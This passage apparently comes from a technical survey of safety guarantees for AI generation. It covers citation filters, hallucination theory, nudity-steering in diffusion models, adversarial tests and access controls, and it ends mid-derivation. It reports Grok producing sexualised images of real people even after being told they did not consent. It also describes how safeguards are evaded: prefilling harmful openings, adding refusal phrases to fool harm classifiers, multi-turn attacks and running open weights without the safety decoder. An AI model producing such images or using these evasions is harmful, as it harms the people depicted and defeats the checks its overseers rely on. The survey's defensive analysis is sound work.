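*CiteGuard* (ICML 2026) tests, for each sentence, the hypothesis that the retrieved evidence does not support it. The p-value, estimated from calibration examples, is the probability that an unsupported sentence would score at least as well as the one being tested. Testing many sentences at a fixed cut-off would let some unsupported ones through by chance, so CiteGuard uses a stricter procedure. Its basic form sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and keeps the $k$ sentences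 with the smallest p-values.

Say an answer has five sentences with p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The filter keeps only the first three sentences.

On two datasets, CiteGuard reduced the share of unsupported claims among those shown from 28–31% to below 10%, and kept 86–92% of the supported ones. This filtering also shortens answers. For example, if 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the filter keeps 90% of the supported claims, or 630, it can keep at most 70 unsupported ones without exceeding 10%, so at least 30% of the text disappears. Kotte's formula for the minimum any such filter must withhold gives 22% here, so the filter is not far from the best possible.

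CiteGuard's guarantee is weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's in one respect. It bounds the average share of unsupported claims, while theirs bounds the chance that an answer contains any false claim. If the average share is 10%, an answer with ten claims would typically contain one unsupported claim.

*CGRiC*, also from ICML 2026, is designed to discard less text. It maps which claims depend on which, computes a risk bound for each claim, and combines these into a bound on the chance that any incorrect claim passes unnoticed. In the simplest case, the combined bound is the sum of the individual bounds, so five claims with a risk of at most 2% each give a total of at most 10%. If the total is too high, the system repairs the doubtful claim instead of discarding the whole answer. It met its risk targets while abstaining 31% less than methods that accept or reject whole answers.

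CGRiC's bounds use information lift. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) defines a token's lift as $\log P(y \mid x) - \log S(y)$, where $P$ is the model's probability given the prompt and $S$ is a generic baseline's probability. A high lift indicates that the model is adding specific information, but a confidently wrong date can also have a high lift, so the bound depends on calibration against verified claims.

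Calibration examples that are too easy can badly weaken such guarantees. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), the calibration set paired claims with irrelevant passages from the same paper. A threshold that caught 90% of these mismatches caught only 37% of the human-labelled unsupported claims in another dataset. Recalibrating on realistic errors restores the guarantee but sends more claims to human reviewers.

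### Falsehood, coverage and abstention

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that even a model trained only on true statements can be bound to produce false ones about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new. A calibrated model here is one that gives new statements about as much probability as they have in reality. But it has no way to determine which of 365 dates is right for a person absent from its training data, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In general, the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts seen once, minus a term for miscalibration and some small corrections.

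The theorem applies to calibrated models, but a decoder doesn't have to preserve calibration. It could replace every birthday the model is unsure of with "I don't know", which would remove the falsehoods but make the output a poor match for the training data. Kalai and Vempala make the same point with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), noting that a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise abstains never hallucinates. They blame benchmarks for much of the problem, because a test that gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention rewards guessing.

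The proposed remedy is to state a required confidence $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With $t = 75\%$, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. If a model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is $p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%.

Abstention avoids falsehoods by giving up coverage. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that some such trade-off is often unavoidable. In its version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, a generator sees random examples from an unknown language, which here stands for the set of true statements. The generator is consistent if it eventually produces only new, valid strings, and it has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it has not seen. For most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a large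 class, which includes next-token predictors, has both properties.

For most collections of candidate languages, a generator that learns from valid examples alone cannot guarantee both consistency (producing only valid strings) and breadth (being able to produce all of them). If it could, one could identify the language by finding the candidate that matches the strings the generator can produce, but identifying the language from such examples is impossible for these collections. A decoder that declines whenever it is unsure has the same limitation, because it gains consistency by losing breadth.

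Kalavasis and colleagues prove that both properties are achievable for every countable collection if the generator also sees strings from outside the language, labelled as such. Their impossibility result is therefore no argument against guides trained on both true and false statements. But the positive result holds only in the limit, and it assumes that the set of true statements is one of the candidate languages.

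### Statements with a checked proof

One unusually strict way to trade coverage for truth in mathematics is to release a statement only with a proof that passes Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model may write faulty proofs, but the checker rejects them. If Lean's axioms are true and the checker works correctly, every released statement is true, even when the prompt is adversarial. The system only filters finished proofs and retries after failures, so it needs no guide to judge partial outputs.

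However, the system outputs only what it can prove. This excludes infinitely many true statements of arithmetic, as the earlier theorems imply, and nearly everything people say about politics, history or medicine.

The rule can still admit a great deal. It would have blocked the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, for more than 160 years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To trust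 the result, people need to check only the formal statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms it relies on.

Those parts need a human reader, because a formal statement can mean something different from its everyday counterpart. Lean's main library, for example, defines division by zero to equal zero, so "1 divided by 0 equals 0" is a theorem there. A system that translated this theorem into plain English without the definition would release a false statement, even though the formal proof is valid.

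One could extend the rule to other subjects by adding facts from a database as axioms. A proof would then show only that a statement follows from the database.

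## Evidence on sexual content in text and images

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no comparable checker exists for whether a text or image is sexualised, partly because the answer can depend on facts that the output does not contain.

The sentence "Undress to the waist and raise your left arm" is an ordinary instruction in a leaflet on breast cancer screening, but it breaks the rule if a chatbot playing a romantic partner writes it to a user who has asked for no sexual content. Images also depend on context. A clothing shop may generate a picture of an invented adult model in swimwear, but a user who makes such a picture by editing a photo of a colleague who never agreed to it is abusing that colleague, even though the two image files could be identical.

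Applying OpenAI's rules on sexual content and minors requires knowing the ages of the person depicted and the user, but the output doesn't reliably show either. A developer can avoid guessing by treating every doubtful case as if it involved a minor, but this also blocks some content that adults are allowed to see.

Researchers usually measure something narrower than sexualisation, such as nudity, and they define nudity differently. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) uses the detector NudeNet and counts only exposed genitalia. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses the same detector but also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a photo of someone in sandals could count as nudity. Both measures count a nude in an anatomy textbook or a Renaissance painting but not a fully clothed person in a sexual pose.

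### How guidance works in image models

Most of the research on steering away from nudity concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. To train one, developers take an image $x$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise at step $t$. The model learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate a new image, the software starts with pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this, often about 50 times. The early steps determine the overall composition, and the later ones fill in details.

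Classifier guidance changes the predicted noise at each step. Let $p(a \mid x_t)$ be a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished image will have attribute $a$. The sampler then uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\,\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p(a \mid x_t),$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $s$ is the strength. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}$ gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the log-probability fastest. Because the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, the minus sign moves the image towards $a$. If $a$ is "safe" and $s$ is 1, this is the same use of Bayes' rule as in guided text generation, with the value of a noisy image in place of the value of a prefix. A text decoder has to compare separate tokens, whereas an image sampler can adjust every pixel slightly.

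This method needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Classifier-free guidance does without one by running the model twice, with the prompt $c$ and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)].$$

Schramowski and colleagues add a third prediction, for a description $u$ of what the image should not contain. Theirs is a list of about twenty terms that includes "sexual", "nudity" and "violence". Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) subtracts the pull of these terms from the pull of the prompt:

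$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \mu\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, u) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t))].$$

The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the model's representation of the image. It is zero where the prompt does not seem to move the image towards the unwanted concept.

Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for one of these numbers without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.4 with the unsafe list. With $s_g = 7.5$, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With $\mu = 1$, SLD gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95, which cancels two thirds of the prompt's effect. If part of that effect came from something harmless, such as a beach, SLD weakens that part too.

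Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts people had written for Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Software rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a list of banned words would have missed most of them. For the sexual prompts, two detectors flagged 35% of the unmodified model's images. SLD reduced this to 23% at its weakest setting and 6% at its strongest. The researchers believe most of the images still flagged at that setting were false alarms.

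Stronger settings change more of the picture. In one comparison, the medium setting put a nude figure in a bikini, while stronger settings produced something closer to a dress. Schramowski and colleagues point out that an adult artist and a four-year-old need different settings. On ordinary captions, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting. People who compared the images still rated SLD's as equal or better in quality about 63% of the time.

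SLD depends on what the model has learned about the words in the list, including its biases. Given the prompt "Japanese body", Stable Diffusion produced nude images over 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. With SLD, the rate fell to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average.

### What the proofs cover

The subtraction in SLD is a heuristic, but an exact version exists. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, work with the denoiser, which is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. (One can compute it from the predicted noise and vice versa.) Let $u_t$ be the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ came from an unsafe picture. The ordinary denoiser is then a mixture of a safe one and an unsafe one:

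$$E_{\text{all}} = (1-u_t)\,E_{\text{safe}} + u_t\,E_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Solving for the safe denoiser gives their theorem:

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{all}} + \frac{u_t}{1-u_t}\,(E_{\text{all}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

Suppose the expected brightness of one pixel is 0.44 overall and 0.80 among unsafe images, and $u_t$ is 10%. The expected brightness among safe images is then 0.44 + (1/9) × (0.44 − 0.80) = 0.40. The correction is small while the image is probably safe and grows quickly as $u_t$ approaches 1. A sampler that applied it exactly, in small enough steps, would draw from the conditioned distribution. A weaker correction lets some unsafe images through, and a stronger one also removes safe images that resemble them.

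The exact correction would require a calculation over billions of training images at every step, so Kim and colleagues replace the unsafe denoiser with a weighted average of stored unsafe images and part of the weight with a hand-tuned constant. They apply the correction only in the early steps because it damages details later. The theorem does not cover this version. On MMA-Diffusion, a set of prompts designed to elicit nudity, this version reduced the share of unsafe images from 96.2% to 63.3%. When it was combined with SAFREE, which removes unsafe directions from the numerical representation of the prompt, the share fell to 46.9%.

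In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) prove that, for a rule written as a formula, their method produces a final image that obeys the rule for every possible draw of the random noise. The rule is a function $h$, and an image $x$ is permitted if $h(x) \ge 0$. The initial noise almost always breaks such a rule, so the method adds an allowance that is large enough at the start and shrinks to zero by the last step. At each step, the sampler makes the smallest correction that keeps the image within the current allowance.

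In practice, the sampler satisfies only a linear approximation of the condition. Gadginmath and colleagues have no bound on how the errors add up, but they found no violations in their tests. In one test, each generated bedroom had to contain a particular window in a particular place, and in another, the lower third of the picture had to be close to a chosen colour.

Nobody has a formula for nudity, so one could use a detector's score as $h$, but the guarantee would then apply only to the score. A sampler that keeps correcting an image until it passes the detector might make a tiny change that causes the detector to miss the nudity, rather than removing it. Guided text generation has the same problem when it over-optimises a guide.

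### Steering compared with changing the model

Developers can also remove a concept by changing the model's weights, either with further training or by editing the weights directly. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared both approaches with steering on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own steering method, EBSG, works in three stages:

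1. At each step, it compares the direction in which the prompt pulls the image with the direction of the unwanted concept. It intervenes only once the two are similar enough.
2. It locates the parts of the image that match more specific ideas, such as "naked body" or "sexual acts", with the help of example words and pictures.
3. In those parts only, it steers away from the unwanted idea and towards a stated alternative, such as "clothed person".

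The table shows the percentage of images that contained full nudity for four sets of prompts that researchers designed to produce it. The last column is the FID between each method's images and the unmodified model's images for ordinary captions, so a lower number means the method changed harmless images less.

| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D-N | Change to harmless images |
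|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 33.1 | 50.6 | 63.8 | 74.2 | – |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 9.2 | 13.9 | 23.9 | 31.1 | 4.9 |
| SDD (fine-tuning) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 16.4 | 24.5 | 4.7 |
| RECE (weight editing) | 1.4 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| SLD, strongest (steering) | 6.3 | 31.6 | 46.1 | 25.8 | 18.5 |
| SAFREE (steering) | 4.9 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 |
| EBSG (steering) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 6.3 |

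EBSG produced less nudity than either fine-tuned model on all four sets, although its lead over SDD on MMA-Diffusion was only one percentage point. The fine-tuned models changed harmless images less than EBSG did. RECE's perfect score on Ring-A-Bell is misleading because 45.6% of its images were irrelevant to the prompt, for example because they no longer showed a recognisable person. For EBSG, the figure was 1.3%.

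Older detectors often count such ruined images as safe, according to Kil and colleagues. *VisualErase* (2026) reports the opposite mistake in NudeNet, which often flags images that are censored or not explicit. Kil and colleagues therefore used a model that can answer questions about images, and it agreed with human raters on 93% of 43 images in the sexual category. Their scoring is lenient in that it counts partial nudity as safe.

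The choice of detector and scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of method. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MMA-Diffusion, and reports a failure rate of 96.2% without safeguards and 60.1% with SAFREE. Kil and colleagues report 63.8% and 20.2%, so comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between them. Decoupled Safety Control's method decides at each step whether to suppress the unwanted concept strongly, suppress it gently or leave the image alone. Adding it to SAFREE reduced the failure rate to 16.7%, while the two models with changed weights, ESD and RECE, had failure rates of 62.8% and 65.1%. Images for ordinary captions matched their captions slightly less well than the unmodified model's.

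Both studies come from developers of steering methods, who had more reason to tune their own methods than the ones they compared them with. Steering did worse in a study of video. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) found nudity in 55.5% of one model's videos when a negative prompt steered it, and in 48.7% with SAFREE. The rate was 18.6% for a retrained version of the model and 11.1% for the paper's own method. Fine-tuning can also work well on images. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) cut the number of nude body parts that NudeNet found in images for the I2P prompts from 646 to 15, but it warns that such strict suppression may affect how the model handles related subjects.

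Steering methods can limit this kind of damage by intervening selectively. *SP-Guard* (2025) guides only the areas it identifies as unsafe. It was about as safe as SLD's strongest setting and preserved the rest of the image much better. When Kil and colleagues made EBSG intervene at every step instead of waiting for a warning sign, the images matched their prompts less well, and the average share of acceptable images across seven kinds of harm fell from 73.6% to 63.8%. *SafeGuider* (2025) found a small loss on harmless prompts when it skipped the safety check and steered every prompt.

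Suppressing several concepts at once can weaken control over each. On 60 sexual prompts from I2P, EBSG raised the share of acceptable images from 68.3% to 98.3% when it targeted only sexual content, but only to 88.3% when it targeted all seven kinds of harm. The method also left more failures on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, where it raised the average share of acceptable images across the seven kinds from 41.2% to 65.0%, leaving about a third unsafe or irrelevant.

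### Sexual text

Few published studies have measured how well decoding-time methods control sexual text. The guided text generation experiments described earlier measured toxicity or harm in general, and a method can score well on such a measure while handling sexual content badly.

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) describes the closest text counterpart to the image methods. Text diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in tokens over many steps, in any order. Yusuf and colleagues adapt Kim and colleagues' theorem to these models, replacing the stored pictures with up to 1,000 unsafe texts. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, their method reduced the share of outputs that a safety classifier labeled hazardous from 38.4% to 32.6% for one model and from 19.8% to 14.8% for another. These figures combine several kinds of hazard,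 so they do not show how well the method controls sexual content.

The exact theorem does not apply to the working system here either, and Yusuf and colleagues state that it is "not a safety certificate". One weakness is that the method compares the unfinished text with each stored example position by position, so a paraphrase of a forbidden passage, or the same passage with one extra word at the start, may match poorly.

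### Grok and photographs of real people

The research benchmarks mostly concern invented people, but a deployed system failed with photographs of real people. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of people so that they appeared undressed or in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. Industry watchdogs cited in Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) said that at the peak in January, users had Grok undress people in photos thousands of times per hour.

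X first threatened consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. This restriction applied to one public account, and the announcement did not describe a change to the model's training or to the way it generates images.

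Later tests found that other routes to the same model still worked. A reporter for The Verge uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so in its app, in the chatbot interface on X and on a separate website that did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine reporters in which Grok still produced sexualised images when told that the people shown did not consent. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, which carries the Reuters text, adds that some prompts described the subjects as vulnerable or said that the images would humiliate them. Grok's public account no longer produced images in the same large numbers.

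A system normally lacks information about consent, but here the prompt provided it and the system still generated the images. Better information about context would not have been enough, because the system did not reliably act on the information it had.

A rule against all edits that undress a real person would be easier to enforce than one that depends on consent, because the system would not have to determine whether the person had agreed. It would still have to recognise that the photo shows a real person and that the edit undresses them, but the picture and the request usually contain that information. The rule would also block some edits that a consent-based rule would permit, such as those people make to photos of themselves, as The Verge's reporter did.

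Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October. The European Commission is also investigating under the Digital Services Act. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in photos took effect in the first week of December 2026.

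## Tests against adversaries

After X restricted Grok's public account, reporters still got sexualised images from the same model by other routes. Adversaries can likewise look for an unprotected part of a decoding-time system. They may be able to influence the prompt, the sampling settings, the format of the output, the guide or the model's weights.

### Who can influence what

Access depends on how a developer releases the model. In a hosted service, the provider runs the model and the decoder on its own computers, and customers send in requests. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run them with any software they choose.

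| Part | What a change can undermine | Who controls it in a hosted service | Who controls it with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Probability bounds and measured rates | Every user | Every user |
| Sampling settings | Reweighting, and thresholds calibrated under other settings | The provider, or customers if it lets them | Whoever runs the model |
| Output format | A promise that the model will refuse | Customers, within the provider's limits | Whoever runs the model |
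| Guide | The link between a score and what the text means | The provider, though users affect the text it scores | Whoever runs the model |
| Weights | Anything calibrated on the old model | The provider, and indirectly customers who can fine-tune | Whoever runs the model |

If a model's weights are open, an adversary can run it without the decoder that enforces the safety property, rather than attack that decoder. No decoding-time guarantee then applies, not even a proof that masking is sound, because these guarantees cover only text generated with the decoder in place.

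In a hosted service, a mask that enforces a formal rule works for every prompt, but a calibrated bound does not cover an attacker who rephrases a request, asks for a re-encoded answer or spreads the request over a conversation. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe final reply in only 38% of a set of human-written attack conversations, although such models reliably refuse most direct harmful requests.

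Changing the sampling settings can't make a masked token possible again, because a probability of zero stays zero at any temperature, but it can weaken reweighting. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 5$, applying a temperature of 2 after reweighting raises the lower-value token's probability from 17% to 31%. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic rejects requests that change the temperature or two related settings. Keeping the decoder's own settings secret is less reliable than blocking changes. Wang and colleagues' survey of decoding methods cites evidence that ordinary customers can cheaply work out a service's decoding algorithm and its configuration.

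A provider can also weaken safety by accident while trying to speed up generation. Some versions of speculative decoding accept drafted tokens that the large model would not have chosen. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this harms safety much more than usefulness.

Customers can often impose an output format, such as a JSON schema in Anthropic's structured outputs. A strict format may leave no room for a refusal, so the provider has to decide whether the format or the refusal takes precedence. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a more cautious default, under which an organisation must allow the feature before anyone can use it. Customers could once also write the opening of the model's answer, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for controlling format. Such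 requests can now return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

Attackers can exploit errors in the guide without access to it, because they influence the text it scores. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine classifiers for harmful text and found that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful response could change the verdict to harmless. For the worst-affected classifier, at least one of three such phrases, placed at the start, changed the verdict on 38% of the harmful responses. Unrelated phrases changed it on less than 1%. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in that classifier's training data were labelled "unharmful", so it had apparently learned to treat the wording of a refusal as evidence of safety. Suppressing a small number of internal components cut the average failure rate of seven of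 the classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4%.

Fine-tuning changes the model that the guide was built for. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on a small set of harmful examples. The models then complied with 97–98% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, but simple classifiers reading their hidden states could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A guide that reads hidden states might therefore survive fine-tuning, but the result doesn't show that an old guide would still work, because the researchers trained new classifiers for the altered models.

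### Steering with a small, safer model

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, address a common weakness of safety training. Many models refuse harmful requests mainly through their first few words, and if an answer has already begun to comply, they tend to carry on. One can train a model to recover from such an opening, but this is expensive for a large model. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) trains only a small one and uses it to steer the large one:

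1. The small model drafts three tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities at the same positions.
2. The decoder chooses each token from a mixture of the two models' probabilities.
3. After every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens on which the small model's draft agreed with the mixture's choice.
4. If the ratio is high, the decoder mostly follows the large model and favours tokens that both models rank highly. If it is low, the decoder also considers tokens that only the small model ranks highly, and gives that model more weight.

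The mixed score of a token $v$ is

$$P_{\text{large}}(v) + \alpha\,[P_{\text{small}}(v) - P_{\text{large}}(v)],$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.3 when the match ratio is high and 0.8 when it is low, in the settings for Llama 2. Suppose the large model gives 70% to a token that continues a harmful answer and 10% to one that starts a refusal, while the small model gives them 10% and 80%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the scores are 0.52 and 0.31, so the harmful answer continues. With $\alpha = 0.8$, they are 0.22 and 0.66, and the refusal wins.

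In the main test, the researchers supplied the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer and let the system continue. They used another language model to judge the results. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with 20 tokens, along with scores on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack success without SSD | With SSD | Mathematics without SSD | With SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
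| Llama 2, 7B | 34.2% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.8% | 5.9% | 81.8% | 75.2% |

SafeDecoding, an earlier method that steers only the first few tokens the model writes, left the attack success rate for the smaller Llama 2 model at 34.5%. It did better against three kinds of prompt-based attack. On Vicuna, these attacks succeeded 58–86% of the time without protection, 8–18% with SSD and 0–4% with SafeDecoding.

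SSD caused little over-refusal. On XSTest, a benchmark with harmless questions that sound dangerous, the smaller Llama 2 model wrongly refused 20.0% of these questions without SSD, 20.8% with SSD, and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. As in ordinary speculative decoding, the drafts also made generation faster.

The method works only where the small model behaves more safely than the large one. If both models would answer a harmful request, the match ratio stays high and the decoder does not intervene. The paper reports no attack aimed at the match ratio, so its success rates may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows how the method works.

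### Forcing the start of a refusal

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) instead checks the prompt before generation starts. For each prompt, a detector calculates how training the model to answer "Sure" would change its weights, and does the same for "Sorry". It compares both changes with those for ten known unsafe prompts, using only the parts of the weights that best separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. If both are similar enough, the decoder writes one or two tokens of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there. Otherwise the model answers normally.

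The tests used harmful requests and real users' prompts, not attacks designed to evade this detector. In the table, "attack success" is the share of harmful prompts that got through. GradSafe is an earlier detector that uses only the word "Sure".

| Method | ToxicChat: attack success | ToxicChat: false positives | XSTest: attack success | XSTest: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 32.3% | 15.5% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
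| GradSafe | 33.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| SafeDecoding | 7.4% | 62.9% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 27.3% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 3.3% |

On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, attack success was already 0.5% with ordinary decoding and fell to 0.2%.

The paper's main result is a 52% cut in false positives relative to GradSafe. The cut holds on XSTest, though attack success there rose from 5% to 9%. False positives increased on ToxicChat. The 3.3% false-positive rate reported for XSTest is a share of all 450 prompts. The paper's other figures imply that the method flagged 15 of the 250 harmless ones, or 6%. The harmless prompts it refused included questions about contraception and about asking a roommate to move out.

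The figures probably describe the detector rather than the finished answers. The method can only add refusals to the model's own, so it could not have reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest from 57.6% to 3.3%. Chiniya and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to adaptive attacks and unfamiliar languages, and that they have not tested it on multi-turn conversations.

The paper describes the forced opening as a guarantee of "first-token safety". For a flagged prompt, the answer does begin with the chosen words at any temperature, but the guarantee covers only those words. The opening usually makes a safe ending more likely, but the decoder doesn't control what the model writes next, and some texts that begin with "Sorry, I can't" go on to give harmful instructions. The paper counts refusals by matching phrases, which can hide this problem because an answer that apologises and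 then complies may count as a refusal.

How much the opening helps depends on the model's training. Ma and colleagues had ordinary chat models state a decision before each reply. When they forced the decision to be "refuse" in 104 attack conversations, every reply was safe. By the $3/n$ rule, this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% on similar conversations. When they also wrote the first few tokens of a harmful reply after the decision, most of the protection disappeared. This attack is outside their threat model, in which an attacker controls only the user's messages.

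Tian and colleagues found much worse results in a model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. For 32 requests, this model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal, yet 22 of its answers began as refusals and then became harmful. A decoder that forced the same opening would have had little effect on those answers.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a model must be able to recover throughout generation. SSD partly allows this by checking the match ratio repeatedly, but its threshold falls while the ratio stays high, so the check becomes less sensitive later in the answer. Protecting only the opening may still be enough against some attacks. *Secure Speculative Decoding* corrects only the early tokens, and it remained effective in tests against attacks that tried to delay the harmful part.

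### Why average error says little

Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the harm that adversaries cause. Let $\alpha$ now be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an adversary, $\sigma$ the probability that this adversary gets a forbidden output, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no use has a negative loss, then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\sigma\lambda.$$

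The right-hand side counts only successful attacks, and adding the losses from all other uses can't make the total smaller.

If one use in 1,000 is adversarial and 2% of those succeed, a million uses yield about 20 forbidden outputs. If each causes at least $50,000 in damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, even if the system never fails for anyone else. The average failure rate would then be only 0.002%, which would look excellent in a test on ordinary prompts.

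The bound also applies to decidable policies. Only a sound method guarantees that $\sigma$ is zero for every adversary, and one attacker's failure does not show that a method is sound. Published success rates estimate $\sigma$ for particular attacks, but a real attacker can choose the one that works best. For Vicuna with SSD, the relevant estimate is therefore the 18% success rate of the strongest of the three prompt attacks, not their average.

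Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of five attempts would reduce this to about 10%, provided the attacker can't open another account.

### Controlling access and monitoring accounts

Someone can combine harmless answers to separate requests into something harmful, which no check on individual outputs can detect. Providers therefore also control who may use a model and monitor what each account does.

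Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, while a version with the same capabilities, Claude Fable 5.2, is more widely available. Companies that resell access can identify the end customer behind each request, so Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer without cutting off the company. Classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains.

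When customers fine-tune a hosted model, the provider can control the training process. Tian and colleagues' method adds eight fixed safety examples to the training. These examples keep the model's first-token probabilities close to the original model's and train it to complete its refusals. On average, the method lowered attack success by 72 percentage points compared with unprotected fine-tuning, and the models wrongly refused 2.7% of harmless XSTest prompts.

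Finding a pattern across requests requires a record of them. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for 30 days, and customers who want no data retained need Anthropic's express permission to use either model.

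## Direct comparisons with output filters

An output filter and a guided decoder can use the same classifier. The filter applies it to text the model has already written, while the decoder uses it to choose the next token. Using the classifier during decoding can save time and produce more useful answers, but it doesn't make the classifier better at recognising what a text means.

### Why retrying and perfect guidance give the same outputs

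Suppose a classifier either passes or rejects each finished answer. Let $Z$ be the probability that it passes the base model's answer to a given prompt.

A filter with retries lets the model write a complete answer, discards it if the classifier rejects it, and repeats this until an answer passes. It returns a particular passing answer $y$ on attempt $k$ if the first $k-1$ attempts fail and the next one produces $y$. This has probability $(1-Z)^{k-1}P(y)$. Adding up all the attempts gives

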